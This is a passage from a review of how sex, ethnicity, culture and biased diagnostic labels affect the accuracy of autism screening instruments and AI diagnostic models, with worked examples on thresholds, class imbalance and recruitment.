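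Among typically developing toddlers, girls did better than boys on 10 of the 18 measures, including understanding language. If autistic girls score like autistic boys while non-autistic girls score better than non-autistic boys, these measures should identify autism slightly more easily in girls than in boys. However, the sex difference clearly varied between autistic and typically developing toddlers on only four measures, and Nazari and colleagues did not test a diagnostic model.

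The way the study recruited and diagnosed toddlers may have hidden some differences between boys and girls. Most of the toddlers were recruited through a parent questionnaire on which autistic boys scored worse than autistic girls, so it may have missed girls with subtler signs. A diagnosis also required an ADOS-2 score in the range of concern, so autistic boys and girls were bound to have somewhat similar scores on that test. However, the study found one autistic girl for every 3.5 boys, slightly more girls than expected from the national ratio of 1 to 3.8.

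*Visual Attention in Joint Attention Bids* (2024), a smaller study, did find a sex difference in gaze. Autistic boys spent less time looking at faces than autistic girls in three of four conditions, while typically developing boys and girls did not differ. The sample included about 56 autistic toddlers, a number inferred from the published statistics. A model that treats spending less time looking at faces as a sign of autism would give such girls lower autism scores than the boys, but the sex difference may be specific to this task.

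Across wide age ranges, whether autistic males or females seem more affected depends on who rates them. *Is There a Bias Towards Males in the Diagnosis of Autism?* (Cruz, Conde-Pumpido Zubizarreta and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 67 studies of 16,066 autistic people, aiming to exclude those with intellectual disability. On the ADOS, clinicians rated males' social behaviour as more affected by 0.26 standard deviations, a small difference that would put the average male's score as worse than about 60% of females' scores. On a questionnaire, parents and teachers rated females as worse by a similar amount. Cruz and colleagues suggest that adults expect more social skill from girls, or that girls hide difficulties in a clinic that their parents see at home. The analysis did not control for age.

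*A comparison of the presentations of males and females with autism* (Tsirgiotis, Young and Weber, 2023) compared these sources for children at one Australian clinic. The study included 156 diagnosed children, half of them girls, and 66 children who had many autistic traits but fell just short of a diagnosis. The table gives the average share of the listed social and communication signs that each source reported.

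| Source | Diagnosed boys | Diagnosed girls | Boys just below threshold | Girls just below threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | 46.4% | 47.1% | 22.5% | 29.5% |
| Diagnosticians | 38.8% | 33.2% | 16.9% | 14.6% |
| Teachers | 63.0% | 40.8% | 36.6% | 30.6% |

Parents reported about as many signs of autism in diagnosed girls as in diagnosed boys, but teachers reported far fewer in girls. A model that used teachers' answers would probably score these girls lower than the boys, while one that used parents' answers might not. Sex may not explain all of the difference in teachers' reports, because 41% of the diagnosed boys had a language delay, compared with 8% of the girls. The girls were also older, though the analysis adjusted for age.

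The evidence is mixed on whether boys show more repetitive behaviour than girls. Cruz and colleagues found no significant sex difference in total scores. But in *Behavioral gender differences across Pre-School Children with Autism Spectrum Disorders* (2022), boys averaged 4.36 on the repetitive-behaviour part of a parent interview and girls averaged 2.42. The school-age girls in *Sex/gender differences in autistic traits, intelligence and executive functions* (2026) also showed fewer repetitive behaviours than the boys.

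Girls' intense interests may also be harder to recognise. Clinicians in the 2026 school-age study informally noted interests in crafts, hairstyles, fashion and particular animals such as foxes. *Autistic interests* (2026) found cooking, fashion and knitting among the topics of online posts, but most of the posts came from forums for women, so it cannot show how the sexes differ. A parent might plausibly answer "no" to a question about unusual interests because a daughter's topic is common, however absorbed she is in it, but this is an inference.

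### The girls whom studies leave out

Most of these studies compare children who already have a diagnosis. Tsirgiotis and colleagues point out that this is circular. If clinicians expect autism to look as it does in boys, they will mainly diagnose girls who fit that expectation, and a study of those girls cannot show how autism looks in the others.

*Diagnostic tests don't miss girls with autism, study suggests* (Furfaro, 2019) reported the same argument over an unpublished study of 10,000 autistic children, nearly 1,500 of them girls. Boys and girls scored almost identically on three common instruments. The paediatrician Kristin Sohl objected that the study left out girls whom the tests had missed. Somer Bishop, who led the study, replied that if girls were missing a diagnosis because they scored lower, the diagnosed girls should also score noticeably lower than the boys.

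Bishop is right that some difference between the sexes should remain among diagnosed children, but it can be much smaller than the real one. Suppose autistic boys average 12 points on a test and autistic girls 10, with a standard deviation of 4, and clinicians diagnose only children who score at least 8. They would miss 31% of the girls and 16% of the boys, and the average gap among the diagnosed children would be 1.1 points instead of 2. Girls whom nobody refers for assessment would not affect the comparison.

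In Tsirgiotis and colleagues' group just below the threshold, parents reported more signs in the girls than in the boys, as one would expect if girls need more signs to get a diagnosis. This is a partial answer, because the group had only 20 girls and no independent test shows which of them, if any, are autistic.

### Camouflaging

Camouflaging means hiding autistic traits or compensating for them in social situations. A girl might copy other people's facial expressions, force herself to make eye contact or suppress repetitive movements. *Systematic Review of Autism in Women* (Muiño Tato, 2026) lists camouflaging among the reasons girls are diagnosed late.

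Researchers measure camouflaging in two main ways. The first is to ask people, usually with the Camouflaging Autistic Traits Questionnaire (CAT-Q). Cruz and colleagues pooled ten CAT-Q studies covering 1,172 people, and females scored 0.30 standard deviations higher than males. Seven of the studies tested adults and three tested adolescents. Girls averaged higher than boys in two of the adolescent studies and lower in the third. Results for adults also vary. The review *Measuring Social Camouflaging in Individuals with High Functioning Autism* (2023) describes a study of 502 autistic adults in which women reported more camouflaging than men, and a university sample with no gender difference.

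The second method looks for a mismatch between the traits a person reports and the signs a clinician observes. *The impact of camouflaging autistic traits on psychological and physiological stress*, a 2025 twin study, compared ADOS-2 scores with answers to the Autism Spectrum Quotient (AQ), the questionnaire family that includes the AQ-Child. Parents answered for 167 participants, and the other 148 answered for themselves. *Camouflaging in Autism* (2023) notes that the mismatch method misses unsuccessful attempts to camouflage, which the CAT-Q is meant to include. A mismatch can also have other causes, such as a parent overstating a child's traits or an examiner overlooking them.

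Neither method shows how camouflaging changes what a camera or microphone records. Camouflaging could make people look at faces for longer, make their facial movements look more typical or smooth the timing of their conversation, but these effects are inferred. The age gap is a bigger problem for claims about current products, because none of the ten pooled studies tested a child under 13, and Canvas Dx and EarliPoint are for much younger children. Camouflaging may begin before 13, but the CAT-Q results cannot show that it affects either tool.

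### Culture

Cultures differ in how much eye contact people expect, but there is little direct evidence on how this affects autism tools. In *Eye Contact Perception in the West and East*, Uono and Hietanen (2015) asked Finnish and Japanese viewers whether faces were looking at them. The Finns were less likely to mistake a slightly averted gaze for eye contact when the face was Finnish than when it was Japanese. Uono and Hietanen suggest that this is because Westerners encounter more eye contact in daily life. The study tested perception, so it does not show how long autistic or non-autistic children look at faces.

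*Narrative and visual attention in autism spectrum disorder* (Xing, Nayar and colleagues, 2026) more directly compared 56 autistic and 49 non-autistic English speakers in the United States with 24 autistic and 52 non-autistic Cantonese speakers in Hong Kong, aged 6 to 35. Each person told the story of a wordless picture book while an eye tracker followed their gaze. In both places, autistic participants were more likely to leave out key parts of the story.

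The share of words about the characters' thoughts and feelings differed between autistic and non-autistic people only in the United States, where it was about 1 percentage point lower in autistic people. But it was 2.3 points lower in non-autistic people from Hong Kong than in non-autistic Americans. A model that learned from the Americans to treat a low share as a sign of autism could therefore flag many non-autistic people in Hong Kong. Xing and colleagues did not test such a model, and word counts in Cantonese and English are not perfectly comparable.

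A similar problem appeared in how often people moved their gaze between characters and background. Compared with non-autistic Americans, the rate was 2.1 percentage points lower in autistic Americans and 1.9 points lower in non-autistic people in Hong Kong. Xing and colleagues also report that autistic people in both places returned their gaze to the characters more often than non-autistic people did, but this shared pattern is tentative because only 15 autistic people in Hong Kong provided gaze data.

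The effect of culture on facial movement and gesture is even less certain. Xing and colleagues cite research suggesting that Asian cultures value emotional restraint more, so a video model might misclassify restraint as a sign of autism. Their own study did not measure facial movement or gesture.

### What parents notice

Parents' answers reflect both the child's behaviour and what the parents consider normal. Carruthers and colleagues cite a Japanese study in which parents' judgements of their child's interest in other children were not linked to autism as they are in the United States. The answers alone do not show whether Japanese autistic children are more interested in other children, Japanese non-autistic children are less interested, or parents pay less attention to this interest.

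Their own study compared AQ-Child answers for 75 autistic and 81 non-autistic children in India, 116 and 190 in Japan, and 488 and 532 in the UK. For each item, they calculated how many percentage points more common the "autistic" answer was among parents of autistic children than among parents of non-autistic children. Five items worked very well in all three countries, and four varied sharply. The table shows the differences for one of the five, followed by the four that varied.

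| Item | India | Japan | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is good at social chit-chat | 75 | 73 | 80 |
| Makes it hard for others to get a word in | about 0 | 60 | 17 |
| Enjoys doing things spontaneously | 23 | 26 | 57 |
| Is often last to understand a joke | 14 | 71 | 62 |
| Enjoys social occasions | 23 | 51 | 56 |

In India, Japan and the UK, parents of 61 to 70% of autistic children said that others struggled to get a word in when their child talked. Parents said the same of 3% of non-autistic children in Japan, 53% in the UK and 63% in India. Carruthers and colleagues speculate that Japanese norms of politeness and respect for elders make constant talking less acceptable, or more noticeable to parents. Enjoyment of spontaneity varied more among the autistic children. About two-thirds of those in the UK did not enjoy it, compared with around 30% in India and Japan, while nearly all non-autistic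 children in all three countries did.

These results show that parents' answers differ between countries, but not that culture is the reason. Japanese parents found the spontaneity question ambiguous and needed an added explanation. The Indian versions used formal words for "joke" and "social occasion". The Indian figures also come from only 78 children, so their margin of error is about 22 points either way. That could account for some of the differences in the table, though not for the gap between India and Japan on talking.

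Average AQ scores also differ between countries. Among about 1,480 people in *The influence of iconicity and autistic traits on novel word learning* (2025), Japanese participants scored highest, followed by Indians, with Brazilians and Americans lowest. A single cut-off would probably flag more people in Japan, even if they only answer the questions differently and don't behave differently. But country accounted for only about 4% of the variation in scores.

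### Culture, ethnicity, language and income

Neither of the studies that compared autistic and non-autistic people across countries can separate culture from language, because participants in different countries used different languages. Carruthers and colleagues also had no data on ethnicity or family income, and recruited autistic children through special schools in Japan, charities in India and a volunteer database in the UK. Differences in schooling, income or the kinds of children recruited could therefore look like cultural differences.

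Family background can matter even within one country and language. Yankowitz and colleagues found that, among American infants from mainly English-speaking homes, those whose mothers had more education had higher babbling ratios at 12 months. If mothers' education differs between ethnic groups in a dataset, a voice model's scores could also differ between those groups, even if culture and autism do not.

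An ethnic category in an American dataset does not show which language a family speaks, how recently it immigrated or what it expects of a child talking to an adult. To separate these influences, researchers would have to record each one separately and compare, for example, families who share a language but live in different countries.

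## Are the diagnoses from which models learn themselves uneven?

A diagnostic model is trained on reference diagnoses made by clinicians, who may miss autism in some groups of children more often than in others. A dataset has label bias when its diagnoses are wrong more often for one group of children than for another.

### How a missed diagnosis gets into a model

If a clinic assesses an autistic girl who talks fluently and makes good eye contact, and judges her not to be autistic, the dataset lists her as non-autistic. Training then lowers the model's score for her and for children who resemble her. With enough such girls in the data, the model learns to treat the traits that misled the clinicians as evidence against autism. If the developer then tests the model on other children assessed by the same clinicians, similar autistic girls are again listed as non-autistic, and the test counts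 each one the model misses as a correct answer.

Suppose a study includes 100 autistic and 100 non-autistic children of each sex. Clinicians diagnose 90 of the autistic boys but only 70 of the autistic girls, and they make no false diagnoses. Tool A, which has learned to copy the clinicians, flags 90% of the children they diagnosed and 10% of those they did not. Tool B flags 90% of the autistic children, diagnosed or not, and 10% of the non-autistic children.

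| | Tool A, boys | Tool A, girls | Tool B, boys | Tool B, girls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity measured against the clinicians | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Specificity measured against the clinicians | 90% | 90% | 83% | 72% |
| True sensitivity | 82% | 66% | 90% | 90% |
| True specificity | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Tool A satisfies equalised odds perfectly, yet it misses 34 of the 100 autistic girls and only 18 of the boys. Tool B treats the sexes equally and finds more autistic children, but it has an equalised-odds gap of 11 points. It flags 27 of the 30 autistic girls whom the clinicians overlooked, and the study counts all 27 as false positives because they had no diagnosis. A developer who selected the tool with the smaller gap would therefore choose tool A.

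More fairness criteria would not help, because they all use the same four counts. If the clinicians were right and the 30 undiagnosed girls were not autistic, the four counts would be the same, and so would every score calculated from them. Telling the two situations apart requires outside evidence, such as a second diagnosis by independent experts, several years of follow-up or a measure of autistic traits that was not used in the diagnosis.

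Reviewers sometimes overlook bias in the diagnoses from which models learn. Muiño Tato describes AI systems whose accuracy did not differ significantly between the sexes and suggests that they could reduce human bias early in the diagnostic process. But if the systems' developers measured accuracy against clinicians' diagnoses, one would also expect equal accuracy from a model that had copied the clinicians' bias.

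### Bias in single items of the ADOS-2

Many reference diagnoses rely partly on the ADOS-2, an observation session where an examiner rates a child's behaviour. Kaat and colleagues traced their Illinois algorithm's unevenness to an interview and an observation that were already uneven, so the ADOS-2 is an obvious place to look for label bias.

A difference in average scores does not show that a test is biased. *Analysis of Race and Sex Bias in the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule* (Kalb, Singh and colleagues, 2022), the largest published item analysis from a single clinic, covered 6,269 children assessed at an American autism clinic between 2014 and 2020. Black children had higher average ratings than white children on all 14 items that count towards the score. Examiners may have rated them too harshly, or Black children may have reached the clinic only when their autism was more marked.

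Differential item functioning (DIF) separates these possibilities by comparing children with the same overall level of autistic traits. An item shows DIF if such children tend to get different ratings on it because of the group they belong to. Kalb and colleagues used a standard model in which the probability that a child is rated at least k on an item is:

P(rating ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b_k)))

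Here θ is the child's level of autistic traits, where 0 is roughly the clinic average. The difficulty, b_k, is the level at which a child has a 50% chance of being rated k or higher. The discrimination, a, is how sharply the item separates children with more traits from children with fewer. The researchers estimate a and b_k for each group and test whether the estimates differ between groups.

In the version for children who speak fluently, for example, b₁ for hand mannerisms such as finger flicking is 0.12 for boys and 0.55 for girls. When the published values are put into the formula, they imply that an examiner would record at least some hand mannerisms in 47% of boys with an average level of traits but only 37% of girls with the same level. On a scale from 0 to 2, the expected rating is 0.17 points lower for these girls than for these boys.

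Biases can also cancel out. In the same version, the expected rating of a girl with average traits is about 0.09 points too low for starting joint attention (drawing another person's attention to something) but about 0.10 too high for gaze. Together the three items lower her total by about 0.17 points, close to the average difference of 0.20 that Kalb and colleagues report for that version. This is a small change in a total that adds up 14 such ratings and can reach 28.

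Researchers tested 14 items in five scoring versions for differential item functioning (DIF), which occurs when children with the same level of autistic traits tend to score differently on an item depending on their group. They tested each item once for race and once for sex in each version, making 140 tests. Sixteen showed significant DIF, while chance alone would produce about seven. Only two items had moderate or large effects: hand mannerisms, which examiners under-recorded in girls, and repetitive interests, which they under-recorded in Black children in one version. Of the eight biased results for race, five made it harder for Black children to get a high rating, two made it easier and one went both ways. The bias never changed the total score by as much as one point.

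Later analyses agree that the totals are nearly fair. *Racial-Ethnic Comparisons of ADOS-2 Algorithms for Young Verbal Children* (2026) compared Black, Hispanic and white children who could speak some words or phrases. *An Examination of Racial Bias in Scoring the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule* (Yu, Wyman and colleagues, 2025) studied fluent speakers who had taken part in research in Philadelphia. Yu, Wyman and Faulk followed with a companion analysis of sex in 2026. Wyman, Yu and colleagues (2026) then pooled four large databases for a conference poster, *Sex Bias in the ADOS*.

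| Analysis | Participants | Comparison | Items showing bias | Effect on total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalb and colleagues | 6,269, under 18 | Black and white; girls and boys | 16 of 140 tests | Under 1 point |
| *Racial-Ethnic Comparisons* | 918 with some words, 881 with phrases, aged 3–5 | Black, Hispanic and white | Some in both versions | Close to zero |
| Yu and colleagues (race) | 735, aged 5–19 | Black, Asian and white | 3 of 24 | 0.23 points (Black), 0.16 (Asian), out of 48 |
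| Yu and colleagues (sex) | 813 | Girls and boys | 6 | About 0.41 points |
| Wyman and colleagues | 19,564, all ages | Females and males | 11 | Modest in most versions |

The studies' findings are much less consistent on which items are biased and in which direction. On three items, examiners in Philadelphia tended to rate Black children as showing more autistic behaviour than white children with the same level of traits, the reverse of Kalb and colleagues' main pattern. These items do not count towards the ADOS-2 classification, but clinicians still see the ratings when they form an opinion. The Asian group had only 21 children, too few to detect even a large bias reliably.

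The evidence on hand mannerisms conflicts too. Kalb and colleagues found that examiners under-recorded them in girls, but the Philadelphia analysis of sex found over-recording. The choice of model may explain part of this. Kalb and colleagues treated autism as one trait, so if girls have fewer repetitive behaviours than boys who are equally autistic overall, the model will show a bias in those items. The Philadelphia analysis used several traits, so it could compare girls and boys with the same level of repetitive behaviour. In the pooled databases, examiners underrated females' social difficulties in the version for adolescents and adults but overrated them in versions for younger or less verbal children. Wyman and colleagues suggest camouflaging as a reason for the result at older ages.

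Small biases in single items could matter more for an AI tool than for the ADOS-2. Yu and colleagues point out in their analysis of race that many new tools rely on a subset of autistic features. A bias that cancels out across 14 items may not cancel out across five, and a model can give the biased item extra weight.

### What these analyses can miss

DIF analysis estimates a child's level of autistic traits from the same ratings that it checks for bias. If examiners underrated girls' traits by the same amount on every item, the girls would appear less autistic and every item would appear fair. Near-zero bias in the totals therefore means that no small group of items is badly out of line with the rest, but it cannot rule out a bias that affects the whole observation.

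Selection is another weakness, because specialist clinics see only children whom someone has already decided to refer. *Sex-Related Measurement Bias in Autism Spectrum Disorder Symptoms* (Burrows, Sung and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by using data from the Baby Siblings Research Consortium, whose 18 sites recruit infants before anyone suspects autism. The data covered 3,106 children with an autistic older sibling and 1,444 without, all assessed with the ADOS between 20 and 40 months of age.

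Among the younger siblings of autistic children, examiners recorded more unusual eye contact in boys than in girls with the same level of social difficulty. Two other items, responding to joint attention and the quality of social approaches, were weaker indicators of social difficulty in girls. No item worked better for girls than for boys. When Burrows and colleagues corrected for bias by sex and age, children's social scores typically moved by about 0.42 standard deviations, almost entirely because of the correction for sex. This is a moderate effect, but it includes movement in either direction, so it doesn't show how many points girls lose. For children without an autistic sibling, the statistical model of social difficulties fitted too poorly to test for bias.

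After the correction, girls still had milder social difficulties than boys on average, and the difference between autistic and non-autistic children was larger among girls. Burrows and colleagues conclude that a girl must differ more from other girls than a boy must from other boys to get a diagnosis. Any single threshold for both sexes would have this effect if girls in general have fewer such difficulties. Whether it is unfair depends on whether clinicians should judge a girl against all children or against other girls, which the data cannot settle. The comparison is also partly circular, because several sites diagnosed autism only in children who reached the ADOS threshold.

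### Who gets a diagnosis, and when

The largest recent study of diagnosis rates by both sex and ethnicity in one English district comes from Bradford, which has large white British and South Asian communities. Shore, Evans and colleagues, in *Sex and Ethnicity Disparities in Autism Diagnosis*, linked the school and family-doctor records of 55,054 children and looked for an autism diagnosis by age 18. They found one for 1,465 children, or 2.7%. Their model gives these rates:

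| | Boys | Girls |
|---|---|---|
| White British | 5.1% | 2.4% |
| South Asian | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| Other | 2.6% | 1.1% |

Girls were 56% less likely than boys to have a diagnosis (risk ratio 0.44, 95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.49), and South Asian children were 73% less likely than white British children (0.27, interval 0.24 to 0.31). South Asian girls were even less likely to have a diagnosis than these two gaps combined would predict, and white British boys were about 11 times as likely as South Asian girls to have one.

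The gap between boys and girls shrank with age. At five, about seven boys had been diagnosed for every girl, but by 18 the ratio had fallen to as low as two to one among white British children and those of other ethnicities. If the final ratio is two to one, then among children eventually diagnosed, girls were less than a third as likely as boys to have a diagnosis by five. A model trained on the records of five-year-olds would therefore learn from many children labelled "not autistic" who would be diagnosed later, and a disproportionate share of them would be girls.

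A low diagnosis rate in a group could mean that clinicians are missing autistic children or that autism is rarer in that group. Shore and colleagues checked this using teachers' ratings of personal, social and emotional development, which every state school in England records for its pupils at age five. Children with low ratings were about five times as likely as others to get an autism diagnosis. South Asian children were at least as likely as white British children to have low ratings, but among children with low ratings, South Asian children were about 71% less likely to get a diagnosis.

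This is good evidence that South Asian children in Bradford are underdiagnosed, though it does not show by how much. Most children with low ratings are not autistic. In *Investigating the association between early years foundation stage profile scores*, an earlier Bradford study of 8,935 children, 72 of the 84 diagnosed children had low scores on a set of autism-related items, but so did 1,283 children without a diagnosis. Teachers may also rate some groups more harshly than others, and Shore and colleagues did not adjust for family income.

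The check is weaker for sex. Teachers rated girls better than boys, so their ratings partly match the difference in diagnoses. Among children with low ratings, girls were still about 56% less likely than boys to get a diagnosis (derived from the published model). But the teachers could have missed the same girls as the clinicians.

American results are less consistent. The Environmental influences on Child Health Outcomes programme (ECHO) compared clinicians' diagnoses with parents' answers to a questionnaire about autistic traits for 8,224 children. The programme's public summary, Lyall and Joseph's *Black Children and Especially Black Girls May Be Less Likely to Receive*, reports lower odds of diagnosis for Black children than for white children with similar levels of traits. *Demographic correlates of autism*, the paper it summarises, reports 24% lower odds, but the confidence interval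 for the odds ratio runs from 0.55 to 1.06, so the data are also compatible with no difference. According to the summary, Black girls were less likely to have a diagnosis but more likely to have high trait scores. If this pattern holds up in other data, it is what label bias would produce.

In US national surveillance, the gap between white children and Black and Hispanic children has reversed. In 2014, white eight-year-olds were 10% more likely than Black children and 20% more likely than Hispanic children to have an identified autism diagnosis. A 2023 report put the rates per 1,000 at 24.3 for white, 29.3 for Black, 31.6 for Hispanic and 33.4 for Asian and Pacific Islander children, according to *Feasibility study of prospective follow-up of neurodevelopmental outcomes in pregnancies*. A study of 318,300 mothers, reported by MDedge, also found slightly more diagnoses among the children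 of Black, Asian and Hispanic mothers, even after adjusting for neighbourhood. But *Social Determinants of Neurodevelopmental Disorders*, another US analysis, found substantially lower odds for Black and Hispanic children after adjusting for families' economic position and neighbourhood. Developers therefore cannot assume that labels from different places or decades are uneven in the same way.

Equal diagnosis rates at age eight can also hide delays. Yu and colleagues cite research in which Black children in the United States were diagnosed at about 64 months, against the national median of 49, and nearly three and a half years after their parents first became concerned. A dataset of three-year-olds would label many of these children non-autistic even if clinicians eventually diagnosed every one.

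### The dispute over the M-CHAT

Label bias also complicates the evidence on the M-CHAT, a screening questionnaire for toddlers. One meta-analysis concluded that it accurately flags autistic toddlers, but earlier studies had found that its validity varies with a child's age and traits. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, covered the disagreement in an article titled "Meta-analysis oversells popular autism screen".

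The two findings could both be right. A pooled sensitivity of 83% is an average that could combine 90% in one group of toddlers with 70% in another. Accuracy could also vary with age, because some autistic children show signs later and might pass at 18 months but fail at 24.

Comparing groups is harder still because screening studies often give a full assessment only to the toddlers whom the questionnaire flags. An autistic child it doesn't flag counts as missed only if somebody diagnoses autism later. Suppose the M-CHAT flags 20 of 30 autistic boys and 20 of 30 autistic girls, a true sensitivity of 67% for both. By the end of the study, doctors have diagnosed eight of the ten missed boys but only four of the ten missed girls. The measured sensitivity is 20 out of 28, or 71%, for boys and 20 out of 24, or 83%, for girls. The questionnaire would appear to work better for girls only because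 doctors were slower to diagnose them.

*Developmental characteristics and accuracy of autism screening among two-year-old toddlers*, an ECHO study of 3,393 children, describes previous findings on the M-CHAT's accuracy as mixed. The study checked the questionnaire against autism-related characteristics as well as reported diagnoses, and analysed children born preterm and at term separately. Checking against traits partly avoids the problem of uneven diagnosis, since a child can have a high trait score without seeing a specialist, but it does not avoid the parents' own biases. For now, the M-CHAT's average accuracy seems much better established than its accuracy in any particular group.

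### Biased instruments or unequal access?

Williams (2022), in *Race and Sex Bias in the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule (ADOS-2)*, a commentary on Kalb and colleagues' study, argues that the instrument contributes little to gaps in diagnosis, and points instead to access to health care, specialist referrals and differences in how readily parents become concerned. The effect sizes support this. A bias of less than one point changes the classification only of children very close to the cut-off, whereas white British girls in Bradford were about five times as likely as South Asian girls to get a diagnosis.

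But Williams goes too far in concluding that the gaps are not due to bias in the specialist evaluation itself. Kalb and colleagues tested the ADOS-2 and had no data on the clinicians' final diagnoses, which also depend on the child's history, interviews and personal judgement. Other instruments may be less fair than the ADOS-2. Muiño Tato cites a study in which girls needed more pronounced delays or more symptoms than boys to pass the cut-off on the Social Communication Questionnaire, which parents fill in. None of the ADOS-2 studies tested South Asian children as a separate group, so they provide little evidence about the widest gap in Bradford.

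Unequal access seems the better explanation for the large ethnic gaps, although the Bradford records do not show whether children dropped out before referral, on the waiting list or at the assessment. The sibling study gives a more direct clue about sex because every child in it was assessed, whether or not anyone was worried. About two boys were diagnosed for every girl, compared with 3.4 among American eight-year-olds. In Bradford, the ratio came close to two to one only by adolescence. This suggests that many girls are missed before they reach a specialist. However, families with more than one autistic child may have an unusual sex ratio, and some girls' difficulties may only become disabling in secondary school, in which case their earlier records were not simply wrong.

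The two explanations affect different AI tools. An autistic child who never reaches a specialist appears in general health records as non-autistic, so a model trained on those records learns the wrong answer for that child. The same child is absent from a specialist clinic's data. Better access to specialists would fix this problem, but it would not help a child whom a specialist assesses and misses. That child is in the clinic's data with the wrong label, and a gaze, video or questionnaire model that treats the clinic's diagnoses as correct would learn the error.

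## How does the choice of children in the training data cause errors?

A model can make more errors for some children than for others even if every diagnosis in its training data is correct. Training gives most weight to the largest group, so the model may not learn signs of autism that are specific to a smaller one. A single decision threshold also tends to suit the largest group. Recruitment can cause errors too, because the kinds of autistic and non-autistic children in the data (the case mix) may differ from those a clinic later tests.

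### The largest group counts most

Training usually minimises the average error across all the children in the data. If there are four autistic boys for every autistic girl, a change that helps boys slightly can lower that average more than one that helps girls a lot.

Suppose a model can use only one of two signs to identify autism, and each sign occurs in 10% of non-autistic children. Sign A occurs in 80% of autistic boys and 50% of autistic girls. Sign B occurs in 60% of autistic boys and 80% of autistic girls. If the training data include 400 autistic boys and 100 autistic girls, sign A identifies 370 of them and sign B identifies 320. Training therefore selects sign A, and the model misses half of the autistic girls. If the data instead included 250 autistic children of each sex, sign A would identify 325 and sign B 350, so training would select sign B.

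Real models can combine both signs, and a model that receives the child's sex as an input can weight them differently for girls. But if the data include only a few dozen girls, its estimates of those weights will be unreliable. Imbalance does less harm where the groups show similar signs. The autistic toddlers in San Diego differed so little by sex that a model trained mainly on the boys might have worked well for the girls.

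### One threshold for boys and girls

Now suppose that a finished model's scores average 0 for non-autistic children of both sexes, 2 for autistic boys and 1.5 for autistic girls, with a standard deviation of 1 in every group. The threshold then has these effects:

| Threshold | Sensitivity, boys | Sensitivity, girls | Specificity, both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 84% | 69% | 84% |
| 0.75 | 89% | 77% | 77% |
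| 0.50 | 93% | 84% | 69% |

At a threshold of 1, the model misses 31% of autistic girls and 16% of autistic boys, but it wrongly flags non-autistic girls and boys at the same rate.

In a sample with equal numbers of autistic and non-autistic children, a threshold of 1 produces the fewest errors for boys, and 0.75 produces the fewest for girls. If the sample has four boys for every girl, the best single threshold is about 0.95, close to the best threshold for boys. With equal numbers of boys and girls, it would still be about 0.88.

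A separate threshold of 0.5 for girls would find 84% of autistic girls, but it would also raise the share of non-autistic girls wrongly flagged from 16% to 31%. The scores of autistic and non-autistic girls overlap more than the boys' scores do (AUC 0.86 for girls and 0.92 for boys), and changing the threshold cannot remove that difference.

### Easy cases and hard cases

Recruitment can make a model seem much more accurate than it will be in practice. Suppose a study recruits children with pronounced autism, who average 2.5 on the same scale, and typically developing children, who average 0. The best threshold is 1.25, which gives a sensitivity and specificity of 89%. A clinic then uses the model on autistic children with subtler signs, who average 1.5, and on non-autistic children with ADHD or a language delay, who average 1. Sensitivity and specificity both fall to 60%, though the model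 and threshold are the same.

Several early studies included very few non-autistic people. *Use of Artificial Intelligence to Shorten the Behavioral Diagnosis of Autism* (Wall, Dally and colleagues, 2012) analysed answers to the ADI-R, a structured interview with parents, for 891 autistic and 75 non-autistic people. It reported that seven of the interview's 93 questions could classify people with 99.9% accuracy, but calling everyone autistic would have been right 92% of the time in this sample. One of its further test sets contained only autistic people (1,654 of them), so it could be used to check sensitivity but not specificity. Other researchers later failed to reproduce the findings with larger and more balanced data.

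Duda, Ma and colleagues (2016), in *Use of machine learning for behavioral distinction of autism and ADHD*, chose a harder comparison group, people with ADHD, but had only 150 of them against 2,775 autistic people. Five questions from the Social Responsiveness Scale (SRS), a questionnaire about autistic traits, separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.965. Duda and colleagues left some of the autistic group out of training (undersampling), which stops the larger group from dominating the result but adds no information about how ADHD varies.

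### Two cohorts in Taiwan

*Clinical correlates of errors in machine-learning diagnostic model of autism spectrum disorder* (2025) tested the effect of recruitment using SRS answers from two Taiwanese cohorts. The clinical cohort had 1,203 autistic and 1,182 non-autistic participants, and the community cohort had 35 autistic and 3,297 non-autistic participants. The researchers trained models on each cohort and examined which people the models misclassified.

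| Training cohort | Test cohort | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical | Clinical | 0.91–0.95 | 0.93–0.94 |
| Community | Community | 0.91–1.00 | 0.89–0.96 |
| Community | Clinical | 0.65 | 0.95 |

The community-trained model missed about 420 of the 1,203 autistic people in the clinical cohort, while models trained on that cohort missed roughly 60 to 110. The higher proportion of autistic people in the clinical cohort cannot explain this, because sensitivity is calculated only among autistic people. Chance is also unlikely to explain it, because a sensitivity of 91% in 35 autistic people has a 95% confidence interval of about 78% to 97%, well above the 65% in the clinical cohort.

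The autistic people in the two cohorts probably answered the questionnaire differently. Those in the community cohort may have had more pronounced difficulties, or 35 people may have been too few for the model to learn the range of autistic traits. Either would explain why the model kept its high specificity but missed so many autistic people in the clinical cohort.

In both models, the non-autistic people wrongly classified as autistic had more emotional and behavioural problems and were more likely to have ADHD. The autistic people the models missed tended to have fewer such problems. Those missed by the community model also had higher IQs and more aggressive behaviour, but fewer social and attention problems.

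This suggests that the models were partly detecting how many difficulties a person had, rather than difficulties specific to autism. This works when most of the non-autistic people have few problems, but it fails for a child with ADHD or an autistic child who is coping well. The higher IQs are also consistent with the Illinois results on cognitive scores.

### Brain scans, mostly of males

The Autism Brain Imaging Data Exchange (ABIDE) is a public collection of brain scans that many research groups reuse. According to *A probabilistic deep learning approach for choroid plexus segmentation*, its two parts include scans of 1,060 autistic and 1,166 non-autistic people from 24 laboratories.

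Most participants in the ABIDE brain-imaging dataset are male. *Sex-Stratified Functional Brain Connectivity Patterns in Autism Spectrum Disorder* (Kanybekova, Askarbekova and Mekuria, 2026) used data from 989 people in ABIDE I, the first part of the dataset, including 422 autistic males and 58 autistic females. That is about seven autistic males for every autistic female, about twice the ratio of diagnosed boys to girls among American eight-year-olds.

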